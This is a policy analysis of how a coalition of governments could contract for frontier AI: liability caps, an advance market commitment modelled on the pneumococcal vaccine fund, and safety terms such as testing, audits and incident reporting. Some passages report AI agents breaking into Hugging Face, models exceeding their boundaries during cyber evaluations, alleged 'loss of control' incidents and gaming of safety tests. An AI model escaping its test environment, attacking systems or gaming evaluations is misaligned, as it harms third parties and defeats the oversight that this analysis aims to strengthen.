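The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, gives member states until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws. It applies to products placed on the market after that date. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A developer can also be liable for defects it introduces in later updates.

Injured people can ask a court to order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm. The developer can't exclude or limit this liability by contract, so a cap agreed with the coalition would not reduce an injured person's claim.

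Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property or the loss of personal data files. A ministry can't use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its computer systems. A family that wrongly lost a benefit payment generally couldn't claim either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. It is less clear whether someone harmed by following a chatbot's advice could claim, because the directive treats software, but not information, as a product.

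A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue when someone's fault led an AI system to cause harm, by letting courts presume a link between the fault and what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claims still depend on each country's own law. The contract therefore matters most for governments' own losses.

Many governments would also struggle to give developers an open-ended indemnity. US law generally forbids federal agencies from promising unlimited payments that Congress has not funded, and British departments normally need the Treasury's approval for large and unusual commitments. In the Pfizer contract, each member state had to declare that it had the legal authority and the money to honour its indemnity. An AI coalition should therefore set a stated maximum on any indemnity it gives.

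### Who would pay for a €500 million loss?

Suppose a flaw in an AI service lets intruders into the six governments' systems, and repairs cost €500 million. The full amount is the governments' own loss, so the caps apply. Together the governments still spend €120 million a year on the service, but now in unequal amounts. They have agreed to split whatever they can't recover in proportion to their spending.

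The coalition could choose among four arrangements:

- **Supplier cap:** the developer pays up to one year's fees, or €120 million.
- **Higher cap for a safety breach:** the limit rises to €400 million if the developer broke a safety term and this contributed to the loss.
- **Insurance:** the developer pays the first €50 million and its insurer the next €300 million.
- **Public fund:** the developer pays the first €200 million and a fund set up by the governments pays the rest.

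The table shows how much each party would pay, in millions of euros. The second column assumes that the developer broke a safety term. If it did not, the result would be the same as in the first column.

| | Supplier cap | Higher cap | Insurance | Public fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 120 | 400 | 50 | 200 |
| Insurer | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Government A (spends 40) | 126.7 | 33.3 | 50 | 100 |
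| Government B (spends 30) | 95 | 25 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Government C (spends 20) | 63.3 | 16.7 | 25 | 50 |
| Governments D, E and F (spend 10 each) | 31.7 each | 8.3 each | 12.5 each | 25 each |

The arrangements affect the developer's behaviour. Suppose a security measure would cost it €3 million a year and cut the yearly chance of this loss from 2% to 1%. The measure would prevent €5 million of losses a year on average, so it is worth taking. But the developer compares the €3 million only with its own share of the €5 million.

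Under the supplier cap, the measure would save the developer 1% of €120 million, or €1.2 million a year, so the developer would skip it. The public fund raises the saving to €2 million, which is still too little to justify the measure. Under a full indemnity like the one for vaccines, the developer would save nothing, so the contract would give it no financial reason to act, though fear of losing customers might still persuade it.

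Insurance works if the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the measure. If it has, a fair premium for €300 million of cover would fall from €6 million to €3 million a year. The developer would also save €500,000 a year from the smaller risk to its own €50 million, for a total of €3.5 million. If the insurer can't check and charges everyone the same premium, the developer saves only the €500,000. Governments would probably also pay part of the premium through a higher price.

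The higher cap gives the strongest incentive if the contract lists the measure among its safety terms. A developer that skipped the measure would face a 2% chance of paying €400 million, an average of €8 million a year, while one that took it would face a 1% chance of paying €120 million, an average of €1.2 million a year. The saving of €6.8 million is more than twice the cost of the measure.

A developer that intends to keep its safety promises also gives up little by accepting the higher cap. It would resist applying that cap to all losses, because other customers would ask for the same terms. If one flaw harmed all its customers at once, even a cap of one year's fees could cost the developer a full year's revenue.

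The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a breach. Pfizer's contract required both a breach of manufacturing rules and action by a regulator. In an AI contract, a missed test or a failure to report an incident could count. The developer should keep the lower cap if it can show that the breach did not contribute to the loss.

The best arrangement for a coalition probably combines the higher cap with the public fund. The fund would pay €300 million quickly, then recover €200 million from the developer if the developer had broken a safety term. Under this rule, the security measure would save the developer €6 million a year, so the developer would still have good reason to adopt it. But small suppliers may be unable to risk €400 million, so the coalition could let them cover part of the obligation with insurance.

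### Should the governments be liable for one another?

Under several liability, each government owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, whoever is owed the money can demand all of it from any one government, which then has to recover the others' shares from them.

Suppose government F refuses to pay its €25 million into the fund. Under several liability, the fund would be €25 million short and the governments waiting for repairs would receive less. Under joint liability, those governments could demand the missing money from A, which would then have to seek repayment from F. The largest and most reliable members would carry most of this risk, so they would probably refuse to join on these terms.

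The vaccine contracts used several liability, meaning that each government indemnified the manufacturer only for vaccines used in its own territory. Germany, for example, would not have had to pay for claims in Romania. This was easy for governments to accept, but it gave a small country no help if it faced unusually many claims.

Losses from an AI failure could be just as uneven. If the whole €500 million loss fell on D and the developer paid €200 million, D alone would owe the remaining €300 million under the vaccine rule, which is 30 times its yearly spending on the service. Through the fund, D would pay €25 million.

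But sharing also weakens D's incentive to be careful, since the other five members would pay eleven twelfths of the fund's costs. The coalition could require the government where the loss occurs to pay the first €20 million of the fund's share. It could also refuse to cover members that ignored the agreed rules on using the AI.

Several liability with a limited guarantee would be a reasonable compromise for the risk of non-payment. If the other five governments covered F's missing €25 million in proportion to their spending, A's bill would rise from €100 million to about €109 million. Each government could agree in advance to pay up to 10% more than its share, which would cover F's default without exposing A to the whole €300 million.

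## Could advance commitments reward safer AI suppliers?

Liability can make developers pay for skipping precautions. Governments could also use an advance market commitment (AMC) to pay developers extra for taking them. An AMC is a binding promise to pay a set price or subsidy to any supplier whose product meets a stated standard.

An advance market commitment (AMC) sets a standard and lets any supplier try to meet it, whereas an advance purchase agreement, like those the EU signed for COVID-19 vaccines, is made with a particular supplier. Under an AMC, buyers pay nothing until a product qualifies, and they don't have to guess which company will succeed. But suppliers have to fund the work themselves and trust that the buyers will keep their promise.

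### How the pneumococcal vaccine commitment worked

In 2007 Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a pilot advance market commitment (AMC) for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The bacterium was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain why manufacturers might not have served these countries without such a promise. A manufacturer has to build a factory before it negotiates a price. Afterwards, buyers can push the price down towards the cost of making each dose, and the manufacturer may still accept because it can't recover the money it spent on the factory. If it foresees this, it builds a smaller factory or none. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

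Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* sets out the terms of its advance market commitment. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for low-income countries, wanted 200 million doses a year. Each manufacturer promised to supply a share of that for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and was entitled to the same share of the fund. A manufacturer that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, was entitled to $375 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 on about a fifth of the manufacturer's doses, bringing the price to up to $7 for those and $3.50 for the rest. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met the technical standard.

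The link between the subsidy and the supply promise matters. Without it, a single manufacturer paid a subsidy of $3.50 a dose would have collected the whole $1.5 billion after about 430 million doses. A factory making 100 million doses a year would have reached that total in just over four years, and one half the size would have collected the same amount in about eight and a half.

### Did the vaccine commitment work?

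GSK and Pfizer signed the first supply agreements in 2010. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines, and manufacturers were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines have saved 700,000 lives, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the AMC was worth its cost, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

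The three economists therefore compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. If that vaccine had spread at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer children would have received it. The evidence is useful, but it rests on one comparison, and all three had helped design the pilot. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, calls for further checks on the estimates.

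A later evaluation published by Gavi found no evidence that the AMC accelerated the development of vaccines already in progress. In *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000, but poor countries lacked it because of its price. The charity also blames shortages between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries, on manufacturers expanding cautiously because of low forecasts.

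MSF mainly objects to who got the money. Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund. The Serum Institute of India, which offered a cheaper vaccine, won $75 million in 2020. *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reports that donors moved the remaining money to a new COVID-19 fund two days after the Serum Institute signed. A company still developing a rival product can't rely on a fund that donors may close before the product is ready.

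MSF also argues that a lower price would have been enough, and that the organisers lacked the cost data to negotiate one. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little was the greater danger, because children would have gone without the vaccine if manufacturers had refused. They calculate that cutting the price to $2 would have been worthwhile only if the chance of refusal was below 1.5%. This assumes the savings would have bought a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638. If that year could have been bought for $150, the limit rises to 25%. They concede that at least one manufacturer would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

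### Paying for something that is hard to measure

Buyers of carbon removal, in which companies take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it, first needed a reliable way to measure what they were buying, whereas vaccine buyers could already measure their purchases in doses.

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, launched an advance market commitment in 2022 to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. According to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), permanent removal had no independent registries or protocols in 2022. Some methods are especially hard to check, such as spreading crushed rock on farmland, which absorbs carbon over a wide area. Registries have since verified deliveries for all the major methods. Under its long-term contracts, Frontier pays on delivery and only for tons that meet all the performance criteria.

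By October 2026 Frontier's buyers had contracted for 1,835,427 tons for $679 million, or about $370 a ton, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%. Many contracts have years left to run, but Frontier warns that suppliers may never deliver some of the tons. More than two-thirds of the deliveries came after November 2025, so a commitment may take several years to produce much.

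Frontier has more discretion than the vaccine commitment because it chooses its suppliers instead of paying anyone who meets a standard. It can reject a supplier that meets the formal criteria but looks unreliable. It has examined more than 500 companies and plans to concentrate its new money on 10 to 15 projects. A public buyer would find that much discretion harder to justify to losing bidders.

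### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) makes the closest published proposal, "advance export market commitments" for American chip companies. The US government would promise them better access to export markets if they built specified security features into their products. This would require no public spending, because export restrictions cost the companies so much revenue that lifting some of them would be a reward. Allied governments that buy AI have no such export permission to offer suppliers.

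*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests rewards of millions or billions of dollars for breakthroughs in AI safety, such as better ways to understand how models work internally. These prizes would reward research, whereas under an advance market commitment (AMC) governments would pay for a safer service that they use.

The Institute for Progress (IFP 2025), an American think tank, says that developers that invest enough to keep out state-backed hackers risk falling behind competitors that don't. An advance market commitment (AMC) might address this problem by paying for better security, which would offset part of the disadvantage.

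There doesn't seem to be a published proposal for an advance market commitment that rewards developers of safer frontier models, so the design below is an illustration with made-up figures.

### A $500 million fund for safer AI

Suppose a coalition's members have one million employees who use AI at work, and each account costs $300 a year. The coalition sets up a $500 million fund and offers any qualifying developer an extra $100 per user per year for five years. If every account qualifies, the fund pays out $100 million a year and runs out after five years.

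| | Pneumococcal vaccine | AI illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A technical profile for the vaccine | Duties on testing, security and incident reporting |
| Assessor | An independent committee | A body that the governments appoint and pay |
| Unit | One dose | One employee's account for one year |
| Top-up | $3.50 on about a fifth of doses | $100 a year for five years |
| Price ceiling | $3.50 a dose | The developer's normal price for businesses |
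| Supplier's duty | Supply for ten years | Keep the safety terms for seven years |

The supplier has to keep the terms for two years after the top-ups end, so that it can't drop them as soon as the fund is empty. The price ceiling follows the supplier's normal price because AI prices and products change too quickly for a fixed ceiling to work well. Tying the ceiling to the normal price also stops the supplier from charging the governments twice for the same safety work.

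Counting users is better than counting the text a model processes, since a developer could increase the amount of text by making answers longer. But governments should pay only for accounts that employees use. The standard should also cover every model the developer offers to members. Otherwise, a developer could qualify with an old model, collect the top-ups and sell its newest model without the safety terms.

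### When would a developer take part?

Meeting the standard costs each developer $60 million upfront and $20 million a year for seven years, a total of $200 million. The cost is the same whether a developer serves 100,000 of the employees or all of them, so it profits from taking part only if it wins enough users.

If members also buy from developers that don't qualify, a developer can keep its existing sales without joining, so it compares only the top-ups with the cost. It breaks even at 40% of the users, because 40% of $500 million is $200 million.

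The sum changes if members buy only from qualifying developers. A developer that stays out then also loses the profit on its sales. If a quarter of the $300 price is profit, one million users bring in $75 million a year, or $525 million over seven years. Together with the fund, $1.025 billion is at stake, and the break-even share falls to just under 20%. The table shows the gain or loss from taking part, in millions of dollars:

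| Share of users | Top-ups | Result if members buy from anyone | Result if members buy only from qualifying developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | −100 | 5 |
| One third | 167 | −33 | 142 |
| 40% | 200 | 0 | 210 |
| 50% | 250 | 50 | 312.5 |

If members buy from anyone, the fund can support only two developers. With a third, taking part would be unprofitable for at least one of them. The coalition could cap each developer's share so that no single developer could take the whole fund. Gavi does this in a newer scheme for vaccine manufacturers, which limits each company to $250 million from a fund of about $1 billion (Gavi, 2026). But as Kremer and colleagues note, reserving money for later entrants weakens the first entrant's incentive.

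The same fund gives developers a much stronger incentive if members buy only from those that qualify, but members must then be willing to forgo a better model if its developer refuses the terms. A coalition using an advance market commitment (AMC) therefore still needs a credible threat not to buy, unless the top-ups alone cover the developer's cost of meeting the terms.

The result also depends heavily on what the standard requires. If meeting it delayed one important release by two weeks, at the $125 million a week assumed earlier, the total cost would rise from $200 million to $450 million. A developer relying on top-ups alone would then need 90% of the users.

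### Can governments specify and check safety?

No regulator certifies frontier models as safe, so the top-ups would have to depend on steps an assessor can verify, such as fixing the weaknesses that evaluators find. Those steps show that the developer took precautions, but they don't prove that the model is safe.

A detailed standard might also reward a compliant product that nobody wants. Kremer and colleagues point out that asking countries to contribute to the price guards against this, since a country won't pay for a vaccine it has no use for. In the AI example, a ministry still pays the full $300, so a developer can't collect top-ups on a safe model that does the work badly.

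The standard will need updating, which can bring back the hold-up problem. Once a developer has spent its $60 million, the governments could keep adding duties without paying more. The contract could allow small updates each year but require a higher top-up for any change that an arbitrator judges expensive for the developer.

Developers might also train their models to pass the tests. Tomei and colleagues warn of "safety washing", in which companies comply superficially, much as some do with environmental standards. It would help to keep the test questions secret and to use an assessor that doesn't depend on the developer for money. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund for assessments, citing the collapse of Enron as a warning about financially dependent auditors. The governments could fund the coalition's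 assessor instead.

Even with a good assessor, penalties are needed to deter cheating. Suppose a developer has half the users and relies on the top-ups alone. It gains $50 million if it complies, but keeps the full $250 million if it fakes compliance and nobody notices. If the only penalty is returning the top-ups, cheating is more profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 80%. A fine of another $250 million would lower that threshold to 40%.

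### Would the fund change what developers do?

A developer with half the users would receive $50 million a year in top-ups, less than 0.1% of the $65 billion annual revenue run rate that Reuters reported for Anthropic. The vaccine subsidy was also small compared with private sales. According to MSF's *Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, 20 year anniversary*, Pfizer and GSK had earned a combined $50 billion from their pneumococcal vaccines worldwide, against $1.2 billion from the fund. They still took part, because a reward only has to exceed the cost of the extra work.

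But sales elsewhere had already given the manufacturers a reason to develop the vaccines, which may be why the AMC did so little for research. An AI fund of this size would be similarly limited. It might pay for secure access for evaluators or better protection against theft, but it wouldn't persuade a developer to build a different kind of model or slow down.

Governments could also end up paying developers for work they would have done anyway. Axios reported that five developers already accept US government testing before release. If two developers each already do $150 million of the $200 million in safety work, the governments would spend $500 million to get $100 million of new work.

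The coalition could avoid much of this by setting the standard above current practice, for example on protection against state-backed hackers. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with a product close to market have the strongest reason to lobby over an advance market commitment's technical requirements, and may try to exclude rivals. Leading AI developers would probably resist a higher standard and argue for one they already meet. The coalition could also ask developers to bid the smallest top-up they would accept, though with so few of them the bids might not be very competitive.

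The profit a developer makes from an AMC can also have side effects. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that choose between making their systems safer and making them more capable in order to win a race. In that model, subsidies for the more safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety when their competitors are almost as safety-conscious. An AMC improves on a general subsidy by paying only for work that meets the standard, but a developer that earns $50 million more than its costs can still spend the surplus on training a more powerful model. The coalition could require it to spend part of the surplus on safety research, although it would be hard to prove that this increased the developer's existing safety budget.

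## What safety and security terms could a buying coalition demand?

Developers that sell frontier models in the EU already have to test them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. In September 2026 the leading American developers also promised to let outsiders check their safety work. A coalition could ask for evidence that a developer is doing these things, and for penalties if it isn't. Asking for the same commitments again would waste bargaining power.

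### Which duties and promises already exist?

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, including frontier models. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They can sign a more detailed code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each new model's risks, normally let outside evaluators test the model, and report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But the Act doesn't entitle a ministry that buys a model to read its risk report or be told about incidents.

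The White House accord of 29 September covers more of a company's work but in vaguer terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the safeguards, work with an outside auditor and have an independent board committee provide oversight. The accord is voluntary and sets no common auditor or testing method.

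Anthropic and OpenAI made stronger promises about embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for a time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

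| Term | EU AI Act and code | Voluntary promises | What a contract could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Tests by the developer and usually outsiders | Access for the US and UK institutes | Access for the coalition's evaluators |
| Notice of model changes | Updated risk reports to the AI Office | Retirement dates for some older models | Notice to ministries and time to adjust |
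| Incident reporting | Reports to the AI Office within 2–15 days | No common deadline | Reports to buyers, including near misses |
| Protection of model weights | Adequate cybersecurity | Internal controls | Proof from an outside specialist |
| Independent audit | No general duty to audit the company | An auditor the developer chooses | A say in the choice, and the full report |
| Embedded evaluators | No duty | Pilots on terms agreed with the developer | Binding rights to access and publication |
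| Logs for the buyer | Mainly for high-risk systems | Depends on the product | Records that ministries can export |
| Continued service | No duty | Standard business terms | Notice, refunds and help with switching |

### How far do the EU's model clauses go?

The EU already offers public buyers model clauses for AI contracts, which a network of authorities developed (European Commission, *Procurement of AI community of practice and EU AI Model Contractual Clauses*). The version for high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit, dates from March 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses*). Buyers can adapt the clauses, which bind a supplier only if they are in its contract (JD Supra, *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*).

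The clauses follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on documentation, logs and human oversight. A coalition could reuse much of that wording. But the clauses cover a finished system that a public body uses for a stated purpose. They don't provide for testing an unreleased model, inspecting the developer's laboratory or responding to a foreign order that cuts off the service. The supplier of a benefits system may be a software company that only rents the model, in which case the contract wouldn't bind the developer.

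### Pre-deployment testing

> The supplier gives the coalition's evaluators access to any model it will offer the ministries, without the model's usual safeguards, when its final tests begin and at least ten working days before release. It answers the evaluators' findings in writing.

This test is the most expensive of the ordinary terms, at €20 million a year in the earlier example. Compliance is easy to check, because the evaluators know when they got access and whether the developer replied. Until the developer has given access and replied, the governments could withhold €24 million a year, a little more than the test costs.

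The contract should also settle the test conditions. ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026) reports that Anthropic authorised the EU's cybersecurity agency to use its Mythos model in early June. A month later the agency still hadn't tested it, because the Commission and Anthropic were negotiating the evaluation requirements. The US ban on foreign access further complicated matters. OpenAI had raised fewer obstacles to testing GPT-5.5, so a coalition could use the terms OpenAI accepted as a starting point with other developers.

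A developer could reasonably set terms for the governments' testing too, requiring them to isolate their test systems and stop a test when something goes wrong. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners.

Ministries shouldn't treat a clean test result as a guarantee. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results may be a poor guide to behaviour in other settings. The results can still help a ministry decide whether to adopt a new model or keep the old one.

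### Independent audit

> An auditor acceptable to both sides checks once a year whether the supplier follows its own safety policies and this contract. The coalition receives the full report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require such audits before they buy AI, especially for health and defence. It defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so a coalition could ask for the second.

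Brundage and colleagues don't expect procurement to solve the whole problem. Some developers sell nothing to governments, and it isn't clear that insurers, investors and business customers would make up for the missing pressure. They also warn that asking auditors for more than they can deliver encourages them to cut corners. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain business if its advice were followed, which makes these admissions more convincing.

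An audit might cost the developer €3 million a year, mostly in staff time. The auditor's report should list what the auditor couldn't see, so the governments can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. If the auditor finds a breach, the developer could have 60 days to fix it before the coalition withholds payment.

The choice of auditor matters as much as the right to an audit. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. The coalition could apply the same rule to auditors and pay their fees itself.

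### Embedded evaluators

> The coalition chooses two evaluators, who work inside the company for six months a year with the same access as an employee who does similar research.

OpenAI's first agreements suggest how much of this a developer will accept. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.

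This is an advance, since outside researchers who investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in July had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). But the assessors have less access than employees. They can't read internal messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist for such work yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

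*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms on publication, which are also mixed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a gap that the coalition's yearly audit could fill.

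Six evaluators working for four months would cost €600,000 if each costs €300,000 a year. Developers worry more about their secrets than about this expense. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at a second laboratory at the same time. The coalition could check compliance by having its evaluators record every request the developer refused, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over access and redactions. If the developer ignored the arbitrator, the coalition could withhold money and publish the refusal.

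### Protection of model weights

> The supplier protects its model weights to at least the standard set in its published safety policy, and lets an outside specialist check this every year. If someone steals the weights, the supplier tells the coalition within 48 hours.

A developer that keeps its existing promises would mainly pay for the inspection, perhaps €1 million. Ministries would depend on the specialist's report. The right to leave without paying the rest of the contract would be a better remedy than damages, because thieves could use a stolen model against anyone and the ministries might find it hard to prove a loss of their own.

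A promise to keep out state-backed hackers, by contrast, could require a developer to rebuild data centres, restrict staff access and slow research across the company. Six governments whose business is worth €30 million in profit to the developer can't expect it to make those changes.

### Incident reporting

> The supplier sends the coalition a copy of every serious incident report on the day it goes to the AI Office. The supplier also reports within five days if a model leaves its test environment or exceeds its authority, even if no harm follows.

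The code of practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Sending buyers copies of those reports would take suppliers almost no extra work. A requirement to report near misses would be new, because the Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to harm.

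The contract should list the events a supplier must report, such as a model reaching the internet from a closed test, instead of asking for "significant" incidents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, shows how far a company and a government could disagree about what needs reporting. The state's attorney general alleges that the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

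The coalition can't easily detect an incident that a developer hides. Its auditor could compare the company's internal records with the reports it sent, and Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers. The coalition should fine the developer for late or missing reports, say €100,000 a day, but never for the incident itself, because that would give the developer a reason to stop looking for incidents. If the developer deliberately conceals one, the governments should be able to end the contract immediately.

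### Notice of model changes

> The supplier gives 30 days' notice before it changes or replaces a model that ministries use, and keeps the old version available for 90 days afterwards. It may fix an urgent security flaw immediately if it tells the ministries within a day.

In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) suggest that contracts should set out how buyers approve model updates. Requiring approval would suit software used for benefit decisions, where two people with the same claim should get the same answer. For a general writing assistant, notice of updates is enough.

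The developer's main cost is the computing capacity needed to keep the old version running. To check compliance, ministries could require a version number with each answer and run the same set of questions every week. These checks would probably detect a replaced model but might miss a smaller change. Brundage and colleagues note that there has been little research on whether outsiders can reliably detect changes to a system's hidden instructions. If the developer changes a model without notice, ministries could require it to refund that month's fee and restore the old version.

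### Logs for the buyer

> For every task in which the model uses government data or takes an action, the ministry can export a record of the input, output, model version and tools used.

Abbasi and colleagues give the example of a case-handling system that records both the AI's recommendation and the official's final decision. If a citizen later appeals, the ministry can reconstruct what happened. Officials can check compliance themselves by picking 100 tasks a month and looking for their records, and they could refuse to pay for any unrecorded use. Business customers want similar records, so the extra cost should be small. Because the logs would contain personal data, ministries should store them on their own systems and delete them after a fixed period.

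### Continued service

> The supplier gives 12 months' notice before it ends the service. If the law forces it to stop sooner, it tells the coalition as soon as the law permits, refunds unused fees and offers the best model it can still supply.

This places little burden on the developer unless it wants to leave. The governments can test their preparations by moving one system in each ministry to a backup model for a day every year. A developer that leaves without notice could be required to pay switching costs up to an agreed limit. The Record reports that the Commission's planned Blueprint on access will include EU-level measures in case access is cut off, so ministries should align their plans with it.

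### Which terms are realistic?

The table ranks the terms using made-up figures for the developer's extra yearly cost.

| Term | Extra cost | Ranking | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to buyers | €1 million | Realistic now | The developer already prepares many of them for the AI Office |
| Logs | €1 million | Realistic now | Other customers want them too |
| Notice of model changes | €2 million | Realistic now | It delays no release |
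| Notice before the service ends | €1 million | Realistic now | It costs little if the developer stays |
| Yearly check on weight protection | €1 million | Realistic now | The law already requires adequate security |
| Audit with full report | €3 million | Realistic with a large coalition | The accord promises an auditor, but buyers would see confidential findings |
| Pre-deployment testing | €20 million | Realistic with a large coalition | Developers already do it for two governments, but it is expensive |
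| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | €5 million, plus the risk to secrets | Unlikely | OpenAI withheld such access even from assessors it had chosen |
| Protection against state-backed hackers | Over €100 million | Unlikely | It would change the whole company |
| Power to delay a release | Over €100 million | Unlikely | It would affect every customer |
| Service despite a US order | No price is high enough | Unlikely | The developer has to obey the order |

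The five terms that are realistic now would cost the developer €6 million in total. Two governments could obtain all five by threatening to leave, because the developer would lose €10 million in profit if they did. Adding the audit and the test would raise the cost to €29 million. The developer would narrowly agree to that if all six governments threatened to leave, since it would lose €30 million in profit without them. If the coalition also insisted on embedded evaluators, the cost would rise to €34 million and the coalition could end up with none of these terms.

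### What if the developer refuses?

The coalition should decide before the tender which terms are worth losing the purchase over. EU buyers can't negotiate away minimum requirements, so a long list of them could leave the buyers without a bidder. The six governments could make the test and incident reports compulsory and give extra points to bids that meet the other terms.

Switching suppliers could defeat the coalition's purpose if the alternative is less safe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment. France's Mistral, China's DeepSeek and xAI all failed, with Mistral last. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades partly reflect how much companies publish. Still, a coalition would struggle to justify, on safety grounds, leaving Anthropic over one missing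 clause for a developer with a failing grade.

A developer might instead offer a separate version for governments. This would suit terms on logs, data storage and stable behaviour, and wouldn't force changes on other customers. But attackers would still have the public version, so testing only the government one would miss much of the risk. Governments should accept a separate version only if their evaluators can also test the underlying model. The coalition would probably have to pay extra for it, too. If the version cost €40 million a year to maintain and the contracts earned €30 million a year in profit before that cost, the governments would need to add at least €10 million a year.

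The US government could also block a term that the developer has accepted. An order like the one in June would stop foreign evaluators from testing an American model. The contract could require the developer to get any permission it needs beforehand. It could also name an American organisation, such as the non-profit evaluator METR, to run the test if foreigners lose access. If the law stops the developer from providing a test or service, the governments shouldn't have to pay for it, but they shouldn't penalise the developer either.

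### A term sheet for six countries

In this illustration, six governments buy AI services together for €120 million a year over three years.

| Subject | The developer agrees to | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Give access to up to four new models a year, ten working days before release, and answer the findings | The governments withhold €24 million |
| Audit | Accept a yearly audit and share the full report | It has 60 days to fix a breach, then loses 5% of that year's fees |
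| Weights | Allow a yearly security check and report theft within 48 hours | The governments may leave |
| Incidents | Copy reports to the AI Office and report near misses within five days | It pays €100,000 a day, and the governments may leave if it hid an incident |
| Changes | Give 30 days' notice and keep the old version for 90 days | It refunds a month's fees and restores the old version |
| Logs | Let ministries export records of each task | The governments don't pay for unrecorded use |
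| Exit | Give 12 months' notice, or refund fees if the law forces it to stop | It pays switching costs up to a limit, unless the law forced it to stop |

In return, the governments would:

- commit to the full €120 million a year, although members could pass unused services to one another
- pay a further €1 million each a year towards the developer's testing costs
- accept one shared test and one audit instead of six of each
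- make no side deals with the developer while the joint contract runs
- keep trade secrets confidential and pay for losses that their evaluators cause
- give up any power to delay a release, and any claim to employee-like access

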